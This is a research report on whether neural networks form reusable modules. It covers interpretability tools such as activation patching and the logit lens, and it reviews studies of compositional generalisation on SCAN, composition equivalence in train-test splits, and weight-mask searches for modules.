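# How neural networks combine learned modules, and whether higher modules can treat lower ones as black boxes

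## What modules, calls and black boxes mean inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by trial and correction on examples, and nobody writes out the steps the finished network will follow. Programmers, by contrast, write a function for one small job, test it, and then use it inside larger functions without thinking about how it works. Whether training ever produces a similar arrangement is an empirical question. If a network's parts combine like a programmer's functions, it may be able to handle new combinations of jobs it already does, and researchers can study or repair it one part at a time. Neither is likely if every part depends on every other part.

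Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained networks compute by examining their internal parts. Much of its recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The numbers a network computes on a particular input are called its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

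*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as sharing a common channel. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

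Each layer has two halves. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel, each taking information from the stream at one token's position and adding it to the stream at another's. The second is a feed-forward block, which passes the vector at each position separately through a large bank of neurons, units that each output a single number.

Reading from the stream and writing to it are both matrix multiplications, and a matrix can pick out a small part of a vector (a subspace) and ignore the rest. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream in a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and never interact, and a head in layer 20 can read exactly what a head in layer 3 wrote. Space in the stream is still scarce, because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has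 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

### A task in two steps

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests language models on tasks of the form g(f(x)), where the model must apply f to the input and then g to the result. In one task, f gives a word's antonym and g translates from English to Spanish, so f turns *bogus* into *authentic* and g turns *authentic* into *auténtico*. The prompt contains ten solved examples and no instructions, and the model must answer immediately, without first writing *authentic*.

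A network asked for the opposite of *bogus* in Spanish could reach *auténtico* in several ways, and the answer alone doesn't show which one it used. It could find the English antonym and translate it, or translate *bogus* first and then find the opposite in Spanish. It could also have learned a direct association between *bogus* and *auténtico* in training, with no intermediate word.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

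The idea that a network contains findable parts, each with a job, took its present form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts the essay among the early efforts that laid the foundation of mechanistic interpretability. *Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that networks are built from features, which are directions in a layer's activations that respond to some property of the input. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that a person can understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though the essay had only anecdotal evidence for this.

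Olah and colleagues' best case was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. The weights from simpler detectors in the previous layer to a curve detector are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, so one can more or less work out the method from the weights. Later neurons use the curve detectors to recognise circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues call such a later neuron a "client" of the earlier one, which is close to the language of software.

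The essay also reported awkward cases, such as a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In another, the network formed a clean car detector and then, in the next layer, spread the car signal over neurons that mostly detected dogs, an overlap the essay called superposition.

Usage has shifted a little since 2020, so this report uses the following definitions. A *module* is a part of a network (neurons, attention heads or weights) that computes one identifiable function. A *circuit* is the subgraph of components that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task. A circuit for producing Spanish opposites might contain an antonym module, a translation module, and the components that carry words to and from them. A *motif* is a pattern of computation that recurs in several places or tasks. In InceptionV1, for instance, separate pathways detect left-facing and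 right-facing dog heads, and a later neuron responds to either. Olah and colleagues saw this pattern of separate cases followed by a union often enough to name it. A *call* is one module's use of another module's output as its input. The *interface* is the set of activations that carry that output, together with the output's format.

Calling a function in a program makes it run, but a transformer's layers run in a fixed order on every input. An antonym module in layer 10 therefore runs whether or not any higher layer uses its result, and it cannot call a module in layer 20. "Module" is an even looser term, and Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find no universally accepted definition across the many fields that use it. They list properties that different fields attach to it, including specialisation, limited dependence on other modules, reusability and replaceability.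 Part of a network can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a set of neurons may compute only antonyms but be impossible to replace without breaking everything above it.

### Three instruments

Ablation is a crude way to find out what a component does. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or some other value, and checks what the network then does worse. Using zero can mislead, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that component in normal use. The damage may then come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the component.

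Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the antonym task would go like this:

1. Run the model on *hot*, whose Spanish opposite is *frío*, and save its activations.
2. Run it again on *bogus*, but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the *hot* run.
3. See whether the answer moves from *auténtico* towards *frío*.
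4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

The pair of prompts and the direction of patching determine what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that handle the language. Copying an activation from a working run into a spoiled one shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from the spoiled run into the working one shows whether it is necessary. If two components must both work, restoring only one has no effect, so an experimenter who tried only that direction would miss both. If either one is enough, spoiling only one has no visible effect. Real models contain similar redundancy. When an experimenter disables the usual head, backup heads partly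 take over, making up about 70 per cent of the lost effect in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching changes only the connection between two chosen components, so it can show whether one feeds the other directly or only through something in between.

The third instrument, the logit lens, reads the model without changing it. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) took vectors from GPT-2's middle layers and applied the conversion that the model normally applies only to its final layer's output. In the version of GPT-2 used there, this conversion turns 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. The top-scoring words often made sense as early guesses. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the lens to a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On the antonym task, the English antonym rose in the ranking before its Spanish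 translation did. On the task of going from a film to its director's year of birth, no trace of the director appeared, even though the model's answers in the cases studied were correct.

A word that appears under the lens is present in the activations but may have no effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank high. The director's absence is therefore weak evidence of a direct association, and the antonym's appearance is a reason to test its effect by patching.

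### When a module counts as a black box

A programmer can call a sorting function without knowing which sorting method it uses. Similarly, a module g in a neural network uses a module f as a *black box*, over a given set of inputs, if replacing f with any module that gives the same outputs on those inputs leaves g's result unchanged. The definition is limited to a set of inputs because the condition may hold for common adjectives, say, but fail for rare ones. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of claims of this kind.

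Every network satisfies the definition if we apply it carelessly. Suppose we cut a transformer between two layers and call everything below the cut L and everything above it U. The output is U(L(x)), where L(x) is the complete state at the cut, across all token positions. If we replace L with another function L′ that gives the same state on every input in the set, then U(L′(x)) = U(L(x)), because the output of the upper layers depends only on the state they receive. This is true even of a network with random weights or one that has memorised every answer, so it isn't evidence of modules.

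The condition becomes informative when the interface is only a narrow part of the state. This part, z, is perhaps the few dozen dimensions that carry the antonym. The rest of the state, r, consists of the results of other modules, traces of the original word, and any by-products of f. The module g then computes G(z, r). A replacement for f that produces the same z may well leave a different r, which may or may not affect g.

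"The same outputs" could mean the same vector z, number for number, or the same answer, the word *authentic*, in any numerical code. The second reading makes the black-box claim much stronger. In software, a function's declared return type determines which reading applies. A network has no declarations, so investigators have to say which reading they are testing.

There are three ways for the claim to fail, and the antonym task can illustrate each.

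The translation module may read something besides the antonym. Suppose that f, while producing *authentic*, also writes to the residual stream that the word is related to forgery, and that g uses this information to choose *auténtico* over *verdadero*. A lookup table in place of f would supply the right antonym without that information, and the translation would change. There is some evidence that states carrying an antonym also carry other usable information. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied an intermediate state from a run that was producing the *German* opposite of one word into a run that was producing the Spanish opposite of another. If the state had contained only an antonym, the model should have moved towards the Spanish opposite of the first word. It did, by 0.20 on average on the paper's measure, but it also moved by 0.24 towards the German answer. The copied state therefore contained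 either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. The state was a full residual-stream vector, much wider than any interface one would propose for f, so copying it is not the same as replacing f's output, and the result does not show that the translation module reads anything besides the antonym.

A module can also fail because its input is in the wrong format. nostalgebraist imagined a network in which every layer first rotates the vector it receives. All the information survives and the computation can be the same, but the logit lens returns nonsense because the unembedding is fitted to the old coordinates. A translation module tuned to particular directions would likewise fail on an antonym written in others. Something similar happens in real models. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit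 lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, and noted that features may take different forms at different layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes their remedy as a learned conversion for each layer. However, a garbled lens reading shows a mismatch with the *output* layer, and two neighbouring modules may still communicate in a format that the unembedding cannot use.

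Lastly, even if f writes the right thing in the right format, other modules may disturb it before the module that needs it can read it. Because so many neurons share so few dimensions, some overlap is hard to avoid, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons actively clear out what earlier layers wrote. The same pair of modules might then work on one prompt and fail on another where a third module is active. Replacing f could even cause such a failure, if the replacement's by-products activate a module that overwrites the antonym.

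### Why modules might settle on shared formats

*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that specialised modules in a trained network will arrive at consistent data formats because they need to cooperate. Its analogy is a Customer who can supply resources and an Artist who can make sculptures. To trade, the Customer must send a message that identifies one sculpture, and the Artist must reply with one that identifies the resources required. If there are few possible sculptures, they can be numbered, provided each number always means the same sculpture. If there are very many, it is better to describe a sculpture by its parts, such as how many people it shows and the expression on each, and then each part of the message also needs a stable meaning. An investigator who worked out the format used between two modules could read every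 message sent in it.

The argument supports only part of the conclusion. A receiver does need signals with a stable meaning, but that doesn't show that different pairs of modules share a format, or that the receiver uses only the official channel. According to the post itself, many of a network's simpler heuristics will probably each read from the network's store of knowledge in their own way.

A commenter under the *Internal Interfaces* post doubted the premise that working software must be modular. The commenter had spent five years reading the source code of the database MySQL, and pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines, with hundreds of variables, that runs in the inner loop of almost every query. It was the product of two decades of optimisation using whatever hack was easiest. The commenter argued that training will likewise connect a neuron to any other that offers useful information,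 regardless of interfaces. Another commenter replied that comments inside the function divide it into five phases, which look much like submodules, but conceded that nobody yet has a good definition of how to identify such natural divisions in a program. Shared formats are therefore best treated as a prediction that experiments can check.

Some recent evidence favours a common format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, identifies vectors that each correspond to a word the model is disposed to say, now or later. These vectors connect more broadly than others with the weights of components before and after them. The paper considers this consistent with a broadcast format that many circuits write and read. It also reports that the format operates only in some layers and that most of the model's features lie outside it. *A Review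 of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But on the much older GPT-2, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found the Anthropic paper's reading method roughly a hundred times worse than the plain logit lens, even at the method's best setting. Together, these results support little more than a common format for some contents in some models.

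### Existence, use and indifference

The statement that a network has an antonym module and calls it like a function combines three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

An antonym module exists if some identifiable part of the network computes antonyms. Ablating that part or reading its weights can provide evidence of this. Showing that another module uses the output requires intervening on the connection between them, since an antonym can sit in the residual stream without affecting the translation. Showing that this use does not depend on how the antonym was computed requires replacing the antonym module with one that works differently inside but gives the same outputs.

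Indifference is informative only if the network uses the module, so use has to be checked first. If the network goes straight from *bogus* to *auténtico* without using its antonym module, one can replace that module with anything and the answer will stay the same. The module then fits the definition of a black box perfectly, but only because nothing uses its output.

The 2020 work on curve detectors gives good evidence of how they work, but it leaves open whether higher modules treat them as black boxes. Olah and colleagues could read the detection method from the weights, and they found circle detectors connected to the curve detectors as one would expect if they used their output. They also built a substitute by setting all its weights by hand, and it closely imitated the original neurons. But the substitute used the same method as the original, and they compared it with the neurons it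 replaced. Testing whether the circle detectors depend on how the curves are found would require giving them curves found by a different method.

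## Testing from outside: does the network handle new combinations of known steps?

The easiest evidence to gather about modules comes from a network's answers alone. An experimenter chooses a few functions, trains a network on some combinations of them, and tests it on combinations left out of training. For example, the network might train on "sort the letters, then drop the consonants" and "drop the consonants, then move each letter one place up the alphabet", and then be tested on "sort the letters, then move each letter one place up the alphabet". Researchers call success on such a test compositional generalisation. They usually measure it by exact-match accuracy, the share of test items on which the entire output is right.

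A network should pass a test on new combinations if it combines reusable parts, and fail if it has memorised each combination separately. But it can also pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with modules, several of which come from how the experimenter splits the combinations between training and test.

### From a thought experiment to a benchmark

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice". Their challenge was partly a prediction that networks would do badly on such new combinations, but *Explainability Through Systematicity* points out that it also included theoretical arguments, which a good test score does not address.

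Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the thought experiment into a benchmark called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one word at a time, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. When they put a random 80 per cent in the training set, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need more, the best result was 20.8 per cent. In the split closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of command. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right.

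The same treatment of "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent. This is probably because the action LTURN had appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", which gave the networks indirect practice with it.

Six years later, the same two researchers largely solved the "jump" test by changing the training. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 short exercises, each in its own invented language. Each exercise contains 14 solved examples, in which *dax* might mean RED and *fep* might mean "repeat the colour before this three times", followed by new phrases to interpret. The meanings change from one exercise to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. On an exercise they also gave to 25 people, the network's answers followed the rules 82.4 per cent of the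 time and the people's 80.7 per cent. A version of the method cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent.

The error rate on SCAN's longer sequences was still 100 per cent. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new exercise resembles the training exercises, but won't enable a standard network to handle exercises that differ from them. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the debate, notes that one can therefore argue that such networks never generalise outside their training distribution.

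### Both parts right, the whole wrong

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the 2023 transformer and examined it much more closely. They read Fodor and Pylyshyn as claiming only that learning by association doesn't guarantee that a network will behave systematically, not that a network can't. Their copy of the network correctly answered 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new queries drawn from the 200 exercises that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation.

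Those exercises mostly change which word means what, and contain little that is structurally new. Each has three function rules, and in 178 of the 200 exercises the three rules have forms that already occurred together in training. Only one exercise has a rule form that training lacked. The average also combines quite different scores, including above 99 per cent on queries with no function and 74.0 per cent on queries whose outermost function can take a whole phrase on each side.

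Willkomm and colleagues then varied one property at a time. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word inputs to 64.5 per cent on eight-word inputs, although all lengths in this range occur in training. It was 16.3 per cent at nine words and below 1 per cent from ten words on. Accuracy also depended on how the phrase was structured. On seven-word phrases with a rule that swaps what is on either side of it, accuracy was 74 to 78 per cent if one side was a single word, but 36 to 51 per cent if both sides were longer.

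The network was about 95 per cent accurate on both old and new pairings of familiar rule components. But when the researchers moved a one-argument function word from after its argument to the front of the phrase, accuracy was 45 per cent, even though the examples demonstrated the rule just as often.

Their most telling experiment combines two functions that the network handles well separately. In it, f swaps the phrases on either side of it, and g leaves them in order. Take the input *a f b g c f d*, in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are words that each stand for one colour. Under one of the two rule orders in the experiment, the correct reading is f(f(a, g(b, c)), d), which works out as follows:

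1. g(b, c) keeps the order and gives b c.
2. The inner f swaps a with that result and gives b c a.
3. The outer f swaps this with d and gives d b c a.

The researchers also posed the two parts as separate queries, *a f b g c* for the inner part and *b c a f d* for the outer part, with the correct inner result already filled in. Over 5,000 such sets of queries, the transformer got the inner part right every time and the outer part right 98.8 per cent of the time, but it got none of the full queries right. In 80.5 per cent of the full queries it completely reversed the order, which would be correct if g were another f. For a chain of g, f and g under the other rule order, it got both parts right in every case but the full query right in only 2.6 per cent.

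The network got the query wrong even though it reproduced all the solved examples. The researchers also checked that the examples determine the answer, since every grammar of the permitted kind that fits them gives the same one. Large language models show a similar pattern on two-step factual questions, where researchers call it the compositionality gap.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the network applies the rules it was shown however they are combined, but it is weaker evidence about modules. At least 99.2 per cent of the errors on these three-function queries had the right colours in the wrong order, so the network identified what the words meant but arranged the results incorrectly. It could contain a working part for swapping phrases and still give that part the wrong input. The results also come from small networks with one kind of training, and nobody has yet measured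 how people do on the same chains.

### When a new sequence is not a new function

Willkomm and colleagues found the familiar structures by analyzing an existing benchmark. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) instead built the training and test sets themselves to control such overlaps. They compared two kinds of transformer. A *direct model* learns only from final outputs, so for "sort, then shift" its training data contains the input and the shifted string. A *step-by-step model* also learns to write the sorted string before the shifted one.

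Their main finding concerns *composition equivalence*, in which two different sequences of functions compute the same overall function. Three of their functions provide an example: *filter* keeps only the vowels, *mode* returns the most frequent letter, and *sort* puts letters in alphabetical order. Applied from left to right, they give:

| Sequence | banana | pepper |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | aaa → a → **a** | ee → e → **e** |
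| mode, sort, filter | a → a → **a** | p → p → **nothing** |

The sequences agree on *banana* because its most frequent letter is a vowel. They disagree on *pepper*, where the second sequence picks out the *p* and then deletes it. If one sequence is in the training set and the other in the test set, a direct model can get *banana* right by reusing the overall function it has already learned. It needs no part for filtering and no intermediate result. (The study's own input strings have six different letters, with ties going to the earliest letter in the alphabet. On a single such string, these two sequences agree whenever the earliest letter is a vowel.)

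Formally, two sequences F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. Since many sequences agree only some of the time, Pruthi and colleagues estimate the agreement on N = 1,000 random inputs:

CE(F, F′) = (number of inputs on which F and F′ give the same output) / N

They link any two sequences whose score exceeds 0.01, and treat each connected cluster as one equivalence class. The overlap between training and test is then

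δ = (number of test sequences that share a class with a training sequence) / (number of test sequences).

With δ = 0, every test sequence computes something unlike anything in training. With δ = 1, every one has a relative there.

The study uses two sets of functions. The *uniform* set has six random one-to-one functions, each of which replaces letters using a fixed table in which no two letters share a replacement. Different sequences of these functions almost never compute the same thing, and the researchers found no duplicates when they compared them on 1,000 strings. The *diverse* set has filter, mode, sort, a function that shifts each letter one place up the alphabet, and two functions that join strings. Many different sequences of these functions compute the same thing.

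On the uniform set, direct models got 0 per cent of the held-out sequences right, for every length from two functions to six. They had learned the training sequences, which they applied to new strings with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. Those sequences also contained enough information to work out the held-out ones, at least for pairs of functions. If "A then B" is held out, one can still compute it by applying "A then C", undoing "D then C", and applying "D then B", because the Cs and Ds cancel. The models did not learn to do this, nor did they learn A and B separately, which would have been more natural.

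Adding a seventh function that does nothing raised the same models to near-perfect scores. "A, nothing, B" and "A, B, nothing" are different sequences that compute the same function, so a random split can put one in training and the other in the test. Some earlier studies used this do-nothing function to pad sequences to equal length, treating it as harmless.

Pruthi and colleagues varied the overlap directly, using six-function sequences from the diverse set. Accuracy was 0.4 per cent when no test sequences shared a class with a training sequence, 10.0 per cent when half did, 44.9 per cent when seven in ten did, and 78.2 per cent when all did. Accuracy stayed below 100 per cent even with full overlap, partly because some equivalences hold only for some inputs and partly because small classes offer too few examples. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained language model, showed the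 same effect.

The threshold of 0.01 looks oddly low, since it counts two sequences as related if they agree on one input in a hundred. The researchers repeated the comparison with stricter definitions:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
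| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the strictest setting, two sequences that agree on 90 per cent of inputs count as unrelated, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. Direct models then score 84 per cent on the supposedly clean test. An experimenter who removed only near-exact duplicates would conclude that these models generalise well.

In the diverse set, sequences in the same class often end with the same functions, so holding whole classes out of training also changes which functions the model has seen in the last position. This may explain some of the drop in accuracy. The uniform set doesn't have this problem, so its zero accuracy is easier to interpret.

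Pruthi and colleagues also tried a practical task from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that asks models to predict a program's output. The benchmark contains several solutions to each problem that compute the same function in different ways. They picked nine problems with six solutions each and fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples. The fine-tuning data covered none, five, or all nine of the problems, and included four of the six solutions to each problem it covered. Accuracy on the remaining solutions improved substantially where the model had trained on other solutions to the same problem, and only minimally where it had not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern.

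In one exception to the coding result, the model improved on a function called minLength without any such help, perhaps because the training data included a similar function under another name. The programs also differ in length and structure, which nobody controlled for, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

### Positions and neighbours

Step-by-step models did far better, staying near perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, including those made of random one-to-one functions, on which direct models scored zero. They did worse when *module coverage* was low. Module coverage is the extent to which training shows each function in the same positions, and next to the same functions, as in the test.

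Pruthi and colleagues measure gaps in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as P favours things that are rare under Q. With T_j for the function in position j of a sequence of length k, and (T, T′) for two neighbouring functions, the measures are

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

D_pair = D_KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′)).

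Suppose only A and B can fill the first position, and A fills it in 90 per cent of training sequences but 10 per cent of test sequences. Before averaging, that position contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. It contributes zero if the training and test proportions match.

As D_pos rose, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model and on both sets of functions. Skewed sampling also reduces the number of different sequences in training, from 360 to 50 at the extreme, so the researchers ran controls with equally few sequences but no skew. On the diverse set, the reduced variety caused some of the loss in accuracy, but a significant part remained after accounting for it. Gaps in neighbouring pairs mattered less on the uniform set, where only extreme cases reduced accuracy. When the researchers made sequences longer or shorter, step-by-step models did well only near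 their training length. Coverage also helps explain this result, since changing the length moves functions into unfamiliar positions.

A function that works only in some positions is unlikely to be a reusable module. But a right answer from a step-by-step model doesn't guarantee that the model used a reusable module. On the diverse set, these models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate strings and still reached the right final answer. This never happened on the uniform set, which offers no such shortcuts.

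### Where scale helps

The most encouraging results come from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained plain feed-forward networks, with no special provision for modules, on large families of related tasks. In their main family each module is a matrix, and a task picks a few of them and adds them up:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x)

Here x is the input, Θ_k is the matrix of module k, z_k is how strongly the task uses that module, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and Ω is an output matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task. If there are M modules and each task uses up to K of them, the number of tasks grows roughly as M to the power K, so nobody can train on them all.

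With 16 modules and three used in each task, the networks' predictions on held-out tasks reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This held for six ways of specifying the task, including giving a few worked examples. In some experiments, Redhardt and colleagues held out at least 99 per cent of the tasks. Performance improved as the family of tasks grew, and the number of training tasks needed rose more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, although they have more room to memorise. The researchers proved that a network can handle a whole family of such tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. It is not known whether ordinary training will always find such a solution.

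Exact equivalence can't explain this success, because the definition of a task family requires different selections of modules to give different functions. The results therefore seem to contradict the zero that Pruthi and colleagues found, probably because the modules combine differently. In the matrix tasks, every module acts on the same x and the results are added, so no module receives another's output. When functions are applied in sequence, a direct model has to work out an intermediate result that it is never given. Redhardt and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that ordinary networks can recombine known modules, but much weaker evidence that one learned part can call another.

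Their networks also needed every module to appear in training, and every group of modules to appear at least sometimes with modules outside it. Results were worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

Redhardt and colleagues also examined the networks' hidden activations. In networks that generalised, a linear formula applied to these activations could recover which modules the task called for. In networks that failed, this information faded in the deeper layers, even if the input had included it explicitly. Networks that generalise thus seem to retain information about which modules a task needs, which they could do without having a separate part for each module.

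### Generalising by substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied chains in which one step's output feeds into another. Their simplest task has three input symbols and the answer f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables. The functions stay the same, and the test uses new combinations of inputs. Equivalence here relates fragments of input, whereas in the work of Pruthi and colleagues it relates sequences of functions.

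If f₁ turns both *p q* and *r s* into the same intermediate symbol, the two pairs are interchangeable, whatever the third symbol is. A learner can discover this from the answers alone if *p q u* and *r s u* give the same result. If it has also seen *p q v*, it can then answer *r s v*. Chang and colleagues call the set of inputs a learner can reach by such substitutions the *coverage* of the training data, and they write k for the number of shared contexts the learner needs before it treats two fragments as equivalent. Coverage is a property of the data, so one can compute it before training any network.

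It predicted the results of GPT-2-style transformers well. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts, and stayed at the chance level of about one in 50 for inputs outside the coverage. The researchers also proved that, for n symbols, a learner of this kind needs about n^c examples to get all combinations of known steps right, ignoring logarithmic factors, with

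c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The measured exponent was 2.26, which corresponds to k of about 2. With that exponent, doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. A twentyfold increase in model size, from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, did not change the exponent. Training on written intermediate steps reduced the exponent for three-step chains from 2.58 to 1.76.

Substitution works poorly when one input affects the answer by two routes. In another of their tasks, x₂ goes into f₁ and also directly into f₂, so two pairs that produce the same intermediate symbol are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. Models that mastered the simpler task did not master this one after the usual amount of training, even when the training set included most of the possible combinations.

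By design, these experiments remove other regularities that a network could exploit. For example, no function appears in both steps, whereas a fact that a language model has learned can be useful at any point in an argument. The limits therefore apply to learning by substitution, but not necessarily to every network.

### Dividing the combinations soundly

An experimenter who wants a held-out score to mean something can take these precautions:

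1. Run every sequence on about a thousand random inputs. Group sequences that agree on even a small share of them, and keep each group entirely in training or entirely in the test.
2. Show each function in every position and beside a range of neighbours, and report D_pos and D_pair with the accuracy. If whole groups tend to end with the same function, choose functions that produce fewer equivalences.
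3. Report new sequences of the trained length separately from longer and shorter ones, and don't pad with a function that does nothing.
4. Check trained sequences on fresh inputs. When a combination fails, pose its steps separately with the correct intermediate result supplied, to find out whether the network had learned them.
5. Break the average down by input length and by the number and type of functions.
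6. If the model writes intermediate steps, score those as well as the final answer.
7. Measure a pretrained model before fine-tuning it, and rename the functions, because its original training data are largely unknown.

### What a perfect score would leave open

Even a perfect score on such a split would not show how the network reached its answers. With the random one-to-one functions, for example, a network could get every held-out pair right by cancelling whole sequences it had memorised, as in the route through C and D, without any part of it ever computing A alone. Willkomm and colleagues therefore treat behaviour as insufficient, and reserve their strongest level of evidence for recovering the rules from a network's internal computations.

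Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for provable compositional generalisation. Part of the condition is that the network's computation must correspond to the true structure of the task. A high score on a finite test doesn't show that a network meets this condition, because the condition is for guaranteed generalisation and the score doesn't establish a guarantee.

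Chang and colleagues found that a model can score well on new combinations without representing the intermediate result in one common form. They trained the model on the two-route task for 36,000 passes through nearly all the possible combinations, and it got 96 per cent of the held-out ones right. Its activations clustered by the intermediate symbol and x₂ together, so the output of f₁ took a different form for each value of x₂, whereas a programmer would expect it to have the same form whatever the input.

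## Finding candidate modules in a trained network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has a separate part for each step, but nothing in a trained network marks where a function is. The function may occupy a few neurons, parts of several attention heads, or weights scattered across every layer. Researchers therefore use automated searches, and some of the parts they report are partly artifacts of the search.

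### Masks over weights

One way to look for an addition module is to freeze a trained network and find the smallest set of its weights that can still add. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed this approach. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used a version that adjusts a list of numbers s, one for each weight, to minimise

L_f(w ⊙ σ(βs)) + λ Σ_i σ(βs_i)

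- w is the list of frozen weights, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask value.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a mask value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 switches the weight off.
- L_f is the task loss, the masked network's error on examples of the function f. It rises if the mask drops weights that f needs.
- The sum is roughly the number of weights kept, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for dropping one more.
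- β sharpens the sigmoid. With s_i = 0.05, the mask value is 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 200. With s_i = −0.05, it goes from 0.49 to 0.00005.

The search starts with a small β, so that mask values change smoothly and ordinary training methods can adjust them. It ends with a large β and then rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. Csordás and colleagues point out that a mask with intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a function the network never had.

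Inverting the mask gives a second test. If the selected weights are a separate addition module, removing them should destroy the network's ability to add and leave its other abilities intact.

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between, so the networks had specialised to some degree. The researchers then trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. When they removed the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2 per cent and its accuracy on the second stayed at 100 per cent. The network had therefore learned addition twice, although one adder would have been enough. This also happened when they fed in the pairs one after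 the other, so that the network did not need to compute both sums at once.

They suggest this is because routing is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, but weights that move data usually change its format too.

Csordás and colleagues also trained networks on all of SCAN, then trained masks on only the training commands from the "jump" split, where "jump" appears by itself. The masked networks did badly on the other "jump" commands, which the full networks could handle. They concluded that the networks had separate weights for particular combinations rather than reusable rules.

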